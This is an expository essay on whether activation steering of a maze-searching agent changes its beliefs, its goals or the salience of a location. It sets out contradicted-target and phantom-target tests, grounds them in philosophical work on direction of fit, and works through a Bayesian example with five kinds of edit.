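# Testing whether steering changed an agent's beliefs or its goals by confronting it with contrary evidence

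## The question and the two tests

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers have applied it to language models, robots and small agents that move about in simulated mazes. When an agent's job is to find an object, steering can send it somewhere the object is not.

An observer can see where the agent went, but it is harder to establish what the steering changed inside it. The agent may now believe that the object is at the new place. It may instead have lost interest in the object and now want to be at the place itself. Or it may be drawn to the place without believing the object is there or wanting to be there.

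The difference matters both for controlling an agent through steering and for learning how the agent works. An agent tends to drop a false belief once it observes the world clearly, but to keep a new goal and use what it observes to pursue it. A researcher who claims to have found a network's goals, but has actually found its beliefs about the world, has misdescribed the network even if every demonstration works.

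Two tests might show whether steering changed the agent's beliefs or its goals. In one, the researcher puts the real object in plain view while the steering sends the agent elsewhere. In the other, the researcher lets the agent reach the place it was steered to, where there is nothing, and watches what it does next. Both tests rely on an idea from the philosophy of mind, that beliefs change when perception contradicts them, while desires persist.

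### Steering an agent in a maze

An agent might, for example, look for a red ball in a maze. At every step it receives a picture of its surroundings, and a neural network turns the picture into a move. The network works in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, combines them using multipliers called weights, and passes on the results. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every picture. An activation is a number that a layer produces while the network processes one input. If someone moves the ball to another corner, many of the activations change but the weights do not.

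A target-tracking feature is a set of activations that varies with where the agent's target is. For example, one layer might contain a grid of numbers that matches the layout of the maze, with the highest number always at the ball's position. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found several such features in a network that guides a mouse through mazes containing cheese. A grid like the one in the example could be the network's record of where the ball is, or part of the computation that determines where the agent goes. Because the agent normally goes to the ball, the numbers would look the same in either case.

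Steering means changing a network's activations while it runs, without retraining it, to change its behaviour. Here the researcher lets the network process the picture as far as the grid, writes a high number at another square, X, and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes the general method, using an agent in a similar grid-like world. A function inserted into the network alters the activations before they reach the remaining layers, and the weights stay the same. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) takes the same approach to robots. The input picture doesn't change, so if the ball is visible in it, the network still receives that information, but when the steering succeeds, the agent walks to X anyway.

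### What the edit may have changed

A belief edit changes what the agent takes to be true, such as where the ball is. An agent edited to believe the ball is at X still wants the ball, so it goes to X to get it.

A goal edit changes what the agent is trying to bring about. The agent now tries to be at X, even if it knows the ball is somewhere else. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's recommendations for testing such agents, calls the task of going to a specific location "PointGoal" and the task of finding an object of a given category "ObjectGoal". The goal edit would turn an ObjectGoal agent into a PointGoal agent, while a belief edit would leave it an ObjectGoal agent that is wrong about where the ball is.

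A salience edit changes how strongly something attracts the agent without changing what it believes or wants. Psychologists distinguish being drawn to a thing from wanting it, though the two look alike. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* separates cognitive wanting, which aims at a goal and rests on expectations about what an act will bring, from incentive salience, a pull that often peaks briefly when a cue appears and makes the cue a "motivational magnet". The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when the smell of a bakery slows someone who has just eaten and has a train to catch. From here on, "want" has only the cognitive sense.

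The edit may also have made the move "up" more likely in every situation, and X happened to be up. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) proposes a criterion that would rule this out. Under this criterion, an edit has changed a state of the computation only if later steps use the new value as the kind of thing it is, such as a location in a maze. A researcher could check this by starting the agent above X. If the edit set a location, the agent should walk down to X, but if it only favoured "up", the agent will walk away from X. Passing this check shows that the agent has a new destination but not why, because a belief edit, a goal edit and a salience edit could each have given it one.

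A network's workings may not divide neatly into these categories. The definitions describe roles that a state can play, and one edit could disturb several roles at once.

### Why the journey fits every explanation

Suppose the ball lies at the east end of the maze, X is at the north end, and the agent stands at a junction between them. Going north is its best move if it wants the ball and believes the ball is at X, or if it knows the ball is in the east but wants to be at X. If it wants the ball and knows where the ball is, going north is a mistake given its goal, but a strong enough attraction to X will still take it there. The path from the junction to X is the same in all three cases, so observing it more closely would not help tell them apart.

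Economists and computer scientists call this the identification problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for working out what people want from what they do, and they summarise the problem in one expression:

π = f(β, r, p)

Here π is the agent's policy, the probability that it takes each action in each situation. The reward r is what each action is worth to the agent, p is its beliefs about what each action leads to, and β is the weight it gives later rewards relative to immediate ones. Anyone who knows β, r and p can calculate π. The observer has to infer β, r and p from π, and many combinations of them produce the same policy. With S situations and A actions, the policy contains S(A − 1) independent numbers, while β, r and p together contain 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A. For a maze with ten squares and four moves, that is 30 numbers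 in the policy and 431 in β, r and p.

The belief that the ball is at X is part of p, because it is an expectation about what will happen if the agent walks to X. The wish to be at X is part of r. The expression has no separate term for salience, because the framework assumes that agents do what they judge to be best.

One solution is to settle some of the unknowns in advance. Rawat and Rust mention economists who studied professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the economists could treat r as given and recover the servers' beliefs about their serves. This doesn't work after an edit that may have changed either the belief or the goal.

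The other way is to watch the agent in changed conditions. Two sets of rewards that produce identical behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour when actions have different consequences. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine its rewards, up to a constant. The proof assumes that both the observer and the agent know how each environment works. A belief edit would undermine that assumption about the agent, so the proof cannot establish whether steering changed its beliefs or its goals. The same strategy can still be used, by keeping the edit fixed and changing what the agent encounters.

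### The tests and their simple predictions

A contradicted target is a steered location that the agent can see is wrong because the real target is in view elsewhere. A phantom target is a steered location that the agent finds empty when it arrives. Both give the agent evidence against the belief "the ball is at X", but that evidence is irrelevant to the wish to be at X.

| What the edit changed | Contradicted target: the real target is in view elsewhere | Phantom target: the agent arrives and finds nothing |
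|---|---|---|
| Belief: "the target is at X" | Turns to the real target | Searches |
| Goal: to be at X | Carries on to X | Stops, satisfied |
| Salience: X attracts more strongly | Follows whichever attraction is stronger | Lingers or drifts back, without treating the target as found |

When the target is contradicted, an agent that wants the ball but wrongly believes it is at X should correct that belief when it sees the ball elsewhere. An agent that wants to be at X should walk past the ball, because seeing it tells the agent nothing useful. The first prediction assumes that the agent expects only one ball. If it thinks there could be two, it could sensibly continue to X when X is nearer than the ball it sees.

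The ball also has to be in the agent's view, not just the researcher's. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built a model of how people interpret one another's behaviour that infers a person's perceptions together with their beliefs and desires. Tests of a steered agent should likewise account for what it perceives, because an agent that walks past a ball it never registered has not disregarded any evidence. Some agents receive a picture of the whole maze from above, so any visible ball contradicts the steered location from the first step.

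At a phantom target, an agent that wrongly believed the ball was at X finds no ball there, so it should look elsewhere. An agent whose goal was to be at X already has what it wanted, so it has no reason to search. This difference depends on the new goal being a place. If the edit had made the agent want a blue ball and expect to find it at X, that agent would also start searching when it arrived.

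Both tests are harder to interpret if steering changed the salience of X. When the ball is in view, the ball and X both attract the agent, so its behavior should shift gradually with the strength of the edit and perhaps with its distance from each. A weak edit would then look like a corrected belief, and a strong one like a new goal. If the agent reaches X and finds it empty, it has no reason to declare success, because it neither expected the ball there nor had X as its goal. It should stay for as long as the attraction lasts. If the attraction fades on arrival, the agent will resume searching for the ball and look as if it had been mistaken. It could also look satisfied, if it treated the empty spot as if it were the ball. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that cues with incentive salience sometimes become targets of consumption themselves.

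### How long the edit lasts, and what the agent can do

The table also assumes that the agent can change its mind, which depends on how the researcher applies the edit. After a one-time edit, the agent's own processing can revise the edited state. In a sustained edit, the researcher reapplies the change at every step, so the agent's own processing cannot undo it. An agent under a sustained belief edit may therefore walk past the ball exactly as an agent with a new goal would.

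Sustained edits are common in practice. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an online post about the mouse network, describes overriding the chosen activations at every position of the mouse. An agent without memory computes all its activations anew from each picture, so an edit must be repeated to last more than one move. Shih and colleagues similarly contrast replacing an activation at one layer with replacing it at every later layer too, within a single pass through a language model. An edit can be brief in time but persist across layers, or the reverse.

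The unedited baseline is how the same agent, when not steered, revises its own mistakes after meeting contrary evidence. Without this baseline, a researcher could confuse an agent that is slow to correct any mistake with one that has a new goal. To measure it, the researcher has to find mistakes the agent makes naturally, and a wrong turn alone is not enough to identify one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a move can be poor in the real maze but appropriate to the maze as the agent represents it. The researcher needs mistakes of this kind, where the agent acts sensibly on a false belief, and must then give the agent evidence that the belief is false.

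A stop action lets an agent end its search or declare the target found. Without one, an agent standing still at X might be satisfied, stuck or undecided. Anderson and colleagues recommended in 2018 that every navigating agent have a stop action, which they called "DONE", for a closely related reason. If an agent is scored as successful whenever it comes close to the goal, one cannot tell from the score whether it understood that it had arrived.

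Object-searching agents still have such an action, but their designers do not treat its use as proof of success. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) counts a search as successful only if the correct object is visible and within one metre of the agent's camera when it stops. By that standard, stopping at a phantom target is always a failure. It still helps show whether steering changed the agent's beliefs or its goals, but less than it first appears to, because agents often use the same action to report finding the target and to give up. In that case, a mistaken agent that reaches X, sees nothing and abandons the search would stop there just as an agent that only ever wanted to be at X would.

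## The philosophical test: beliefs yield to contrary perception and desires endure

The predictions for both tests rest on a distinction that philosophers call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake that rewriting the list would not fix. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the record is wrong and needs correcting. Beliefs are like the detective's record, in that a mismatch with the world calls for changing the belief, while desires are like the shopping list, in that a mismatch calls for changing the world.

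### Smith's criterion

Michael Smith turned the metaphor into a claim about how beliefs and desires behave, first in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and then in the book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Sobel and Copp (2001) quote the book's version at length in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. In that version, a belief that p, where p is any statement about the world, "tends to go out of existence" when its holder has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p "tends to endure" through the same perception and disposes its holder to make p true. Smith was defending David Hume's view that belief alone never moves anyone to act, and had no experiment in mind.

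Applying the criterion to a steered agent takes some care, because it compares a belief and a desire with the same content. A belief edit installs "the ball is at X", while a goal edit installs a desire whose content is "I am at X". (A desire that the ball be at X would be different again. An agent with that desire, if it could carry things, would fetch the ball from the east and put it down at X.)

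When the agent sees the ball in the east, it perceives that the ball is not at X. This conflicts with the belief that the ball is at X, but not with the desire to be at X. That desire conflicts instead with the agent's perception that it is somewhere else, which it has had since its first step.

The phantom target tests both halves of the criterion, because a mistaken agent searches only if it gives up its false belief and still wants the ball. The test does not show whether an agent that wanted to be at X keeps that desire, because the agent is already there. A researcher could check by moving the agent a few squares away. An agent that wants to be at X should walk back, while one that went there for the ball and remembers finding nothing should not.

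An agent with a false belief about the ball also wants, in a sense, to go to X, but that desire depends on the belief. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, borrows a similar case from Bernard Williams, in which someone who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a glass that contains gin mixed with petrol. The wish to drink from that glass depends on a belief about what is in it and would presumably vanish with the belief, while the wish for a gin and tonic would remain. A goal edit has to install a desire to be at X that does not depend on a belief about the ball, because otherwise the desire will yield to evidence just as the belief does.

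### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

Sobel and Copp deny that beliefs and desires behave as regularly as Smith's criterion requires. In their example, Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he remains sure even as he watches enormous black clouds approach and agrees that it looks like rain. Smith's criterion implies that Fred only wishes for dry weather and does not believe it will stay dry, which seems wrong. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds the cases of patients whose delusions resist correction and people on a high platform who believe they will fall although they can see how solid it is.

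A sustained belief edit puts any agent in Fred's position, since the researcher restores the belief as fast as the agent could lose it. Law considers a defence of Smith that fits this case well. A belief might have a tendency to yield even when something blocks that tendency, just as sugar is still soluble when it fails to dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. In a steered agent, the obstacle is the repeated edit, which the researcher can stop. If the agent has a memory, its next moves may then show whether the installed state yields when it is no longer being restored. If the agent has no memory, the state disappears with the edit, whether it was a belief or a goal, so the researcher learns nothing from stopping the edit.

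A one-time edit can also produce a Fred if it installs a belief so firm that seeing the ball once cannot change it. For a simple agent, we can calculate how many sightings would change the belief. Language models that defend facts researchers implanted in them may hold beliefs this firm.

Another of Sobel and Copp's examples is Jim, who is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and would stay sure however things appeared to him. A ball's position is not a necessary truth, but training can lead an agent to treat it like one. An agent that has only ever encountered balls in the northern corner may never have learned to revise a belief about where the ball is. If it hasn't, a belief edit that placed the ball in that corner would survive any amount of contrary evidence.

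Experience can also teach an agent to discount what it sees. In Sobel and Copp's example, a hot, dry road seems to have puddles on it, but an experienced driver has no tendency to stop believing that it is dry. Law uses a similar example to reject the comparison with sugar. A teacher draws two lines of equal length, measures them, and adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal, but the teacher still believes they are equal and shows no sign of even a blocked tendency to give up that belief. Similarly, a maze agent whose training included mirrors or painted decoys might walk past a visible ball because it had learned not to trust such sights. An agent whose pictures had always been accurate would have no such reason to ignore the ball, so a researcher needs to know what the agent encountered in training.

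The opposite problem is that some desires fade. Sue says she roots for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but she switches to another team whenever they start losing. While she supports them, she does want them to win. Law gives a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women rated their health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women had adapted to knowing that care was less available to them. Law interprets this as a desire that disappeared once the women saw that nothing would satisfy it.

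Sue's desire disappears when she sees that it is about to be frustrated. If a goal edit installed a desire like hers, the agent could lose it and look as if it had corrected a belief. Neither test is likely to make such a desire fade, because an agent that sees the ball in the east learns nothing about its chances of reaching X, and an agent standing at X has already succeeded. Fickle desires would be a problem if the researcher blocked the path to X and took the agent's giving up as a sign of belief.

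Smith suggested handling awkward desires through betting: someone who desires p should be willing to buy a lottery ticket with p as the prize. Sobel and Copp reply that Sue wants her team to beat its opponents, which no lottery can award. A researcher could more easily award a place, but offering a steered agent a gamble on a shortcut to X would not show whether steering had changed its beliefs or its goals. An agent that expected to find the ball at X would take the gamble, just as one that wanted to reach X would.

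### What counts as perceiving that the ball is elsewhere

Sobel and Copp's deeper objection concerns the perception that is supposed to remove the belief. In ordinary speech, to perceive that the road is wet is already to believe that it is wet, so defining belief by its response to such a perception would be circular. Smith's phrase "a perception with the content that not p" avoids the circularity, because a person can have that perception while taking it for an illusion. But that person can also go on believing that p, as the example of the driver on the dry road shows.

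They try two repairs. The first is that the perception might have to be one that the agent counts as evidence, but counting something as evidence means holding a belief about it. The second leaves the contrary state unspecified and requires only that it have the content not-p, but then states other than beliefs also yield. An intention to visit Paris tends to give way to a new desire not to go there, and a desire to see Paris tends to give way to a settled contentment with never having seen it.

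The circularity defeats the test only if it is meant as a definition, and Sobel and Copp acknowledge that Lloyd Humberstone did not read Smith as offering one. A doctor can treat fever as a sign of infection without defining infection as fever. But the researcher still has to establish, without relying on the disputed state, that the agent took in the sight of the ball. The target-tracking feature is unreliable evidence because the edit has overwritten it. A safer check is to give the unedited network the same picture. If the agent then turns towards the ball, the picture contains enough for it to act on, whatever we call the states in between.

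That check does not show that the agent can still see the ball during steering. The edit may have produced something closer to a false sighting of a ball at X, which the agent would then weigh against its real sighting of the ball. The Paris example raises another problem. The edit might have given the agent a plan to go to X, and seeing the ball might make it drop that plan. The agent would then turn round just as it would if it had lost a belief.

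### Whether a belief ought to yield

Some philosophers respond to cases like Fred's by claiming only that beliefs ought to respond to evidence, not that they always do. Helton distinguishes these two claims in *The Revisability View of Belief*. Fred's belief fits only the claim about what beliefs ought to do, and defenders of a normative account of direction of fit say that this is enough. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that beliefs are states we have reason to change in light of the world, whereas desires give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition, on which a state is a desire that P if, whenever P is false, the state gives its holder a "subjective reason" to make P true.

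Law notes that even this needs a restriction. The teacher ought to go on believing that the lines are equal however they look, so beliefs ought to yield only to accurate perceptions, or to ones the believer has no independent reason to doubt. Sobel and Copp object that the whole approach reverses the order of explanation. Murders are wrong because of some feature that distinguishes them from other killings, so their wrongness can't be that feature. Similarly, they argue, beliefs ought to respond to evidence because they already differ from desires in some way, and the approach was supposed to explain that difference. Gregory claims to answer two of their objections.

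An experimenter can observe whether a state yields to contrary perception, but not whether it ought to. A network's training doesn't settle which states ought to yield either. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe direction of fit in terms of what is adaptive. An agent does well when its beliefs adjust to the world and when the world comes to match its desires. Training plays a similar part for a network by favouring whatever leads to reward. But it would favour a target-tracking feature equally whether the feature served as a record of the ball's position or as a destination, so the ambiguity that the tests were meant to remove would remain.

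The normative account is more useful for deciding which trials to count. If the evidence was misleading, or the agent had reason to distrust it, failure to yield does not indicate a goal. An experimenter can exclude those trials and then measure what the agent does in the rest.

### States that are both belief and desire

The argument so far assumes that a state is either a belief or a desire. Smith holds that no state could have both directions of fit towards the same content, because it would have to both disappear and persist when perception contradicted that content. Philosophers call such a hybrid a "besire", and *A State of Besire* (2021) offers hope as a real example. Brown believes that he will get a raise until his boss tells him that he won't. He stops believing it at once, but he may keep hoping that the boss will relent until he sees his next pay cheque. Hope persists against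 strong evidence, as a desire does, but gives way to conclusive evidence, as a belief does.

A steered agent in a similar state would give a mixed result. It would carry on to X after glimpsing what might be the ball elsewhere, then start searching when it found X empty. A researcher who ran only the contradicted-target test would report a new goal, and one who ran only the phantom-target test would report a false belief. A very confident belief would produce the same pattern. Researchers can tell the two states apart by varying the strength of the evidence, from a distant glimpse of the ball to a clear view at close range, and seeing when the agent stops heading for X.

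*Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the more radical view that to desire to do something is just to believe that you have a reason to do it. This would explain why people can lose desires in response to evidence. For example, someone who wants to vote Conservative may rationally stop wanting to after learning that there are no good reasons to. The view also avoids Smith's charge of incoherence, because the two directions of fit apply to different contents. The desire represents "I have a reason to go to X" as true and "I go to X" as something to make true.

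If this is right, the agent's goal is also a belief, but the tests can still distinguish it from a belief about the ball's position. Seeing the ball in the east is evidence against "the ball is at X" but not against "I have a reason to be at X", unless the reason was the ball. On this view, the tests show which proposition the agent's behaviour depends on. Other evidence, such as learning that X never brings any reward, might change the goal, so the researcher has to choose evidence that bears only on the ball's position.

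### Goals as predictions held too firmly

The most serious challenge to the tests comes from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. In the version that Yon and colleagues criticise, there are no separate desires. A hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it will not be hungry, and it holds this prediction so firmly that it can remove the error only by eating. How firmly the brain holds a prediction depends on the weight, or precision, it gives the prediction relative to incoming evidence.

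If goals are just predictions of this sort, then beliefs and desires differ only in how strongly they resist contrary evidence. Strengthening an edit could turn a belief into a goal with no sharp boundary between them, and an agent that walked past the ball would have a goal simply because the evidence did not change its prediction.

Yon and colleagues think that treating desires as predictions leaves too much unexplained. Giving a prediction more weight means giving less to the evidence against it, so a prediction that works as a desire cannot also work as a belief that tracks the world. Yet someone reaching for a mug keeps track of where their hand is while trying to move it somewhere else, and can correct the movement if something disturbs it. People with addictions can also feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect no pleasure from.

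The defenders have replies. Andy Clark treats a desire as a prediction of what one would observe after acting, and Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, find promise in the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue instead that newer versions of the theory have quietly brought desires back. In these models an agent compares plans by a quantity that it tries to keep low:

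expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

Ambiguity is lower for plans that are expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty, and risk is lower for plans likely to bring about outcomes the agent prefers. The models store the agent's preferences in a table of numbers called C. They store its beliefs about what it will observe in each place in a second table, A, and its beliefs about where each move leads in a third, B.

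Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but finds itself in an entirely blue world. As it explores, it updates A and comes to expect blue everywhere, but C does not change, and it still prefers red. They take this as the mark of a desire, which guides the choice of plans and is not updated by the rule that updates beliefs. In a maze-running agent of this design, a researcher could tell a belief edit from a goal edit by looking at which table had changed, but the tests are for networks without such labelled parts.

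Storing beliefs and preferences in separate tables is not enough to distinguish them if both tables learn in the same way. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues in which agents came to prefer whatever they observed most often. An agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles. If researchers kept steering such an agent's beliefs toward X, it might come to prefer X, and the belief edit would then have produced a goal.

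### A tendency measured against the agent's own mistakes

An experimenter can take a tendency from Smith and measure it against the unedited agent's behavior. Let b(e) be the share of trials in which the unedited agent abandons a mistaken belief of its own after seeing evidence of strength e, and let s(e) be the share in which the steered agent abandons its course for X after seeing the same evidence. The agent must be able to register the evidence and have no reason to distrust it, and the edit must leave the agent free to revise the edited state.

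Suppose the unedited agent corrects itself in nine trials out of ten when the ball is in plain view and in four out of ten when it catches only a glimpse. If the edit installed an ordinary belief, the steered agent's correction rate, s(e), should stay close to the unedited agent's rate, b(e), as the evidence gets stronger. If the edit installed a goal, s(e) should stay near zero even when the ball is in plain view. If b(e) is near zero, the comparison is uninformative.

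The result is more informative when s(e) follows b(e) than when s(e) stays near zero. If s(e) follows b(e) over several strengths of evidence, a plan or an attraction could explain the match only if it happened to weaken at the same rate as the agent's beliefs. If s(e) stays near zero, the edited state does not behave like the agent's ordinary beliefs, but it could still be an unusually firm belief. Sobel and Copp conclude that beliefs and desires differ across a range of roles, including the inferences they support, so an experimenter could test one of those other roles. If the agent can also follow an instruction to keep away from the ball, the experimenter could give that instruction under the same edit. An agent that believes the ball is at X should then avoid X, however firm the belief, while an agent that simply wants to be at X should go there.

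## A worked example: five edits to one simple agent

How quickly an agent drops an edited belief depends on how firm the belief is and how reliable the agent's observations are. In a simple enough agent, both are numbers, so we can calculate the result of each test. Our example is an agent in a maze of ten cells, one of which holds a ball. It only illustrates how the tests work, and a trained network may work quite differently.

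### The agent and the edits

The agent's design follows *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), a standard source on planning when an agent cannot observe everything that matters. The design has two parts. A state estimator keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and revises these probabilities after every observation. A policy uses the probabilities to choose an action.

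Here the estimator keeps ten probabilities, one for each cell that might hold the ball, and each starts at 0.1. When the agent looks at a cell, it revises all ten by Bayes' rule:

new P(cell) = P(cell) × P(observation if the ball is in that cell) ÷ P(observation)

If the ball is in the cell the agent looks at, the agent sees it with probability 0.9. If that cell is empty, the agent wrongly sees a ball there with probability 0.01.

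The policy gives every cell a score and heads for the cell with the highest one:

score = v × P(cell), plus w if the cell is X

The number v is what the ball is worth to the agent, and w is anything else that draws it to X. In the unedited agent v is 1 and w is 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the policy ignores how far away each cell is.

A researcher now makes one of five edits:

- A one-time belief edit sets P(X) to 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over the other nine cells, which get about 0.0056 each.
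- A sustained belief edit sets the same values again after every look, just before the agent chooses its move.
- A replaced goal sets v to 0 and w to 1, so the agent cares only about being at X.
- An added goal leaves v at 1 and sets w to 0.6, a reward the agent collects once, when it reaches X.
- A salience edit also leaves v at 1 and sets w to 0.6, but here w is a pull. The agent gains nothing by reaching X, and the pull lasts as long as the edit does.

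Until the agent observes something, all five edits send it to X. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the failures of such agents with a similar division into beliefs, preferences and the "decision mechanism" that turns both into an action. It notes that a fault in any of the three can produce the same behaviour. The salience edit counts as a fault in the decision mechanism, because it makes the agent act against its own beliefs and preferences.

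The added goal and the salience edit put the same number in the same place in the formula, so no observer could tell them apart while the agent is on its way to X. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) establishes a more general result: an observer cannot infer what an agent wants from its behaviour without assuming something about how it plans, and watching it in many more tasks will not necessarily help. In this example the two edits differ after the agent arrives, but only because of how they are defined.

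### When the ball is in view

Suppose the ball is in cell Y, in plain view, and the agent has had the one-time belief edit. It considers X 171 times as likely as Y to hold the ball (0.95 against 0.0056). Seeing a ball at Y is 90 times as likely when the ball is there as when it is elsewhere (0.9 against 0.01), so one sighting cuts the ratio from 171 to 1.9. P(Y) rises to 0.33, but P(X) is still 0.64, so the agent keeps walking towards X. A second independent sighting raises P(Y) to 0.98, and the agent turns round.

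A firmer edit takes longer to overturn:

| Sightings of the ball at Y | P(Y) if the edit set P(X) to 0.95 | P(Y) if the edit set P(X) to 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | 0.89 |

An observer who stopped watching after two sightings would wrongly conclude that the firmer edit had installed a goal, when a third sighting would have turned the agent round. Each sighting divides the odds by 90, so a few sightings overturn even an extremely firm belief. If the edit made the agent believe there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the ball was anywhere but X, the agent would turn round after four sightings.

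This arithmetic applies only if the sightings are independent. If the agent is looking at a painted decoy, a second look repeats the error of the first and adds no evidence. Twenty video frames of the same scene may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

The number of sightings the agent needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent facing two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward. Opening the right door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, and listening for the tiger carries a penalty of 1. If each listen is 85% reliable, the agent should keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. At 65% reliability, the difference should be five. An agent that hesitates after seeing the ball may therefore be acting sensibly on poor evidence.

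Under the sustained belief edit, the researcher resets P(X) to 0.95 after each observation and before the next move, so the agent walks past the ball to X however often it sees the ball. The agent with the replaced goal does the same, although it knows where the ball is.

The added goal produces the opposite confusion. The edit left this agent's beliefs alone, so every cell still has a probability of 0.1 when the agent first looks at Y. One sighting raises P(Y), and with it the score for Y, to 0.91. X scores only 0.61, so the agent turns towards the ball. This looks just like an agent correcting a false belief, but this agent never had one. It had two goals, and it turned because the more valuable one had become likely enough to pursue.

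The salience edit has the same effect, since it produces the same scores. If w were 2 instead of 0.6, both agents would walk past the ball, and an observer would think the edit had replaced their goal.

The researcher can expose the added goal by letting the trial continue after the agent has collected the ball. An agent that was only wrong about the ball then has no reason to visit X, while an agent with the added goal can still gain 0.6 there. Many experiments end the trial as soon as the agent reaches the ball, so the researcher never sees this difference.

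### When the agent reaches X and finds nothing

In the phantom-target test, the agent doesn't see the ball on the way to X, and looks for it on arrival. The probability that it looks and sees no ball is 0.1 if the ball is there and 0.99 if it isn't. After the one-time belief edit, P(X) falls from 0.95 to 0.66 the first time the agent looks and sees no ball, and to 0.16 the second time.

The agent still does not leave. It now thinks the ball is probably somewhere else, but each of the other nine cells has a probability of only about 0.09, so X remains its best single guess. A third empty look lowers P(X) to 0.02, and the agent moves on. If the edit had set P(X) to 0.9999, the agent would have stayed for five looks. An agent penalized for walking might reasonably stay longer, because another look at X would incur a smaller penalty than a trip to the next cell. A short pause at X therefore doesn't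 show that the agent is satisfied there.

Failing to see the ball is weaker evidence than seeing it, since an empty look shifts the odds by a factor of about 10 and a sighting by a factor of 90. A firm false belief can therefore be mistaken for a goal for longer at a phantom target than when the ball is in view. Evidence from repeated empty looks still accumulates. In another of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, a robot in a corridor of four cells initially knows only that it isn't in the goal cell. After trying to move east twice without seeing the goal, it is 74% sure that it is in the easternmost cell.

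People interpret this kind of search easily. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) analysed the judgments of 16 people who watched animations of a hungry student choosing between food trucks. In one, the student walks past a Korean truck to check a parking space hidden behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The viewers inferred that the student most wanted a Mexican truck, which was nowhere in the scene. Turning back only makes sense if the student had hoped to find a different truck behind the building.

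The researchers compared the viewers' judgments with those of a model that infers beliefs and desires together, and with those of a simpler version in which the student's beliefs never change. The full model's estimates of the student's beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the viewers' estimates, compared with 0.39 for the simpler version. The simpler version could explain a change of direction only by giving the student very implausible beliefs from the start.

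An agent under a sustained belief edit is like the student in the simpler model. It looks at X and sees nothing, but the edit restores its confidence to 0.95 before it can act on what it saw, so it stays at X for as long as the edit lasts. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that an agent of their design appears to be rewarded "for merely believing that it is in good states". They consider this harmless because the state estimator is built from a correct model of the world, so the agent's beliefs match its real chances. A sustained edit breaks that match, and the agent keeps scoring an empty cell at 0.95.

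The agent with the replaced goal also stays at X, and so does the agent with the salience edit, whose pull of 0.6 outweighs the 0.11 it assigns to each of the other cells. The agent with the added goal collects its reward, then looks for the ball elsewhere. It again resembles an agent that has corrected a false belief, except that it leaves after one empty look instead of three, because it never expected to find the ball at X. In a real agent, with noisier behaviour, a difference of two looks would be easy to miss. If the added goal rewarded the agent for every step it spent at X, the agent might never leave.

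### Giving the agent a way to finish

Three of the five edits leave the agent standing in an empty cell, each for a different reason. A stop action can help tell these three edits apart.

Suppose the agent can end the trial by choosing "done", and normally does so when it is at least 99% sure the ball is in its cell. It has a separate action for giving up. Each step carries a small penalty, so the agent has a reason to finish when it can. The students in Baker and colleagues' model finish in a similar way, with an "Eat" action that ends all further rewards and penalties.

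Replacing the agent's goal also replaces its condition for finishing. Its only goal is now to be at X, so it chooses "done" when it arrives. Under the sustained belief edit, its confidence stays at 0.95, below the required 0.99, so it keeps looking and never chooses "done". Under the salience edit, it stays at X without believing the ball is there, so it doesn't choose "done" either.

| Edit | The ball is in view at Y | X is empty | Uses "done" at X? |
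|---|---|---|---|
| One-time belief edit, P(X) = 0.95 | Turns to the ball after two sightings | Leaves after three looks | No |
| Sustained belief edit, P(X) = 0.95 | Goes on to X | Stays | No |
| Replaced goal | Goes on to X | Stays | Yes, on arrival |
| Added goal, w = 0.6 | Turns to the ball after one sighting | Leaves after one look | No |
| Salience edit, w = 0.6 | Turns to the ball after one sighting | Stays while the pull lasts | No |

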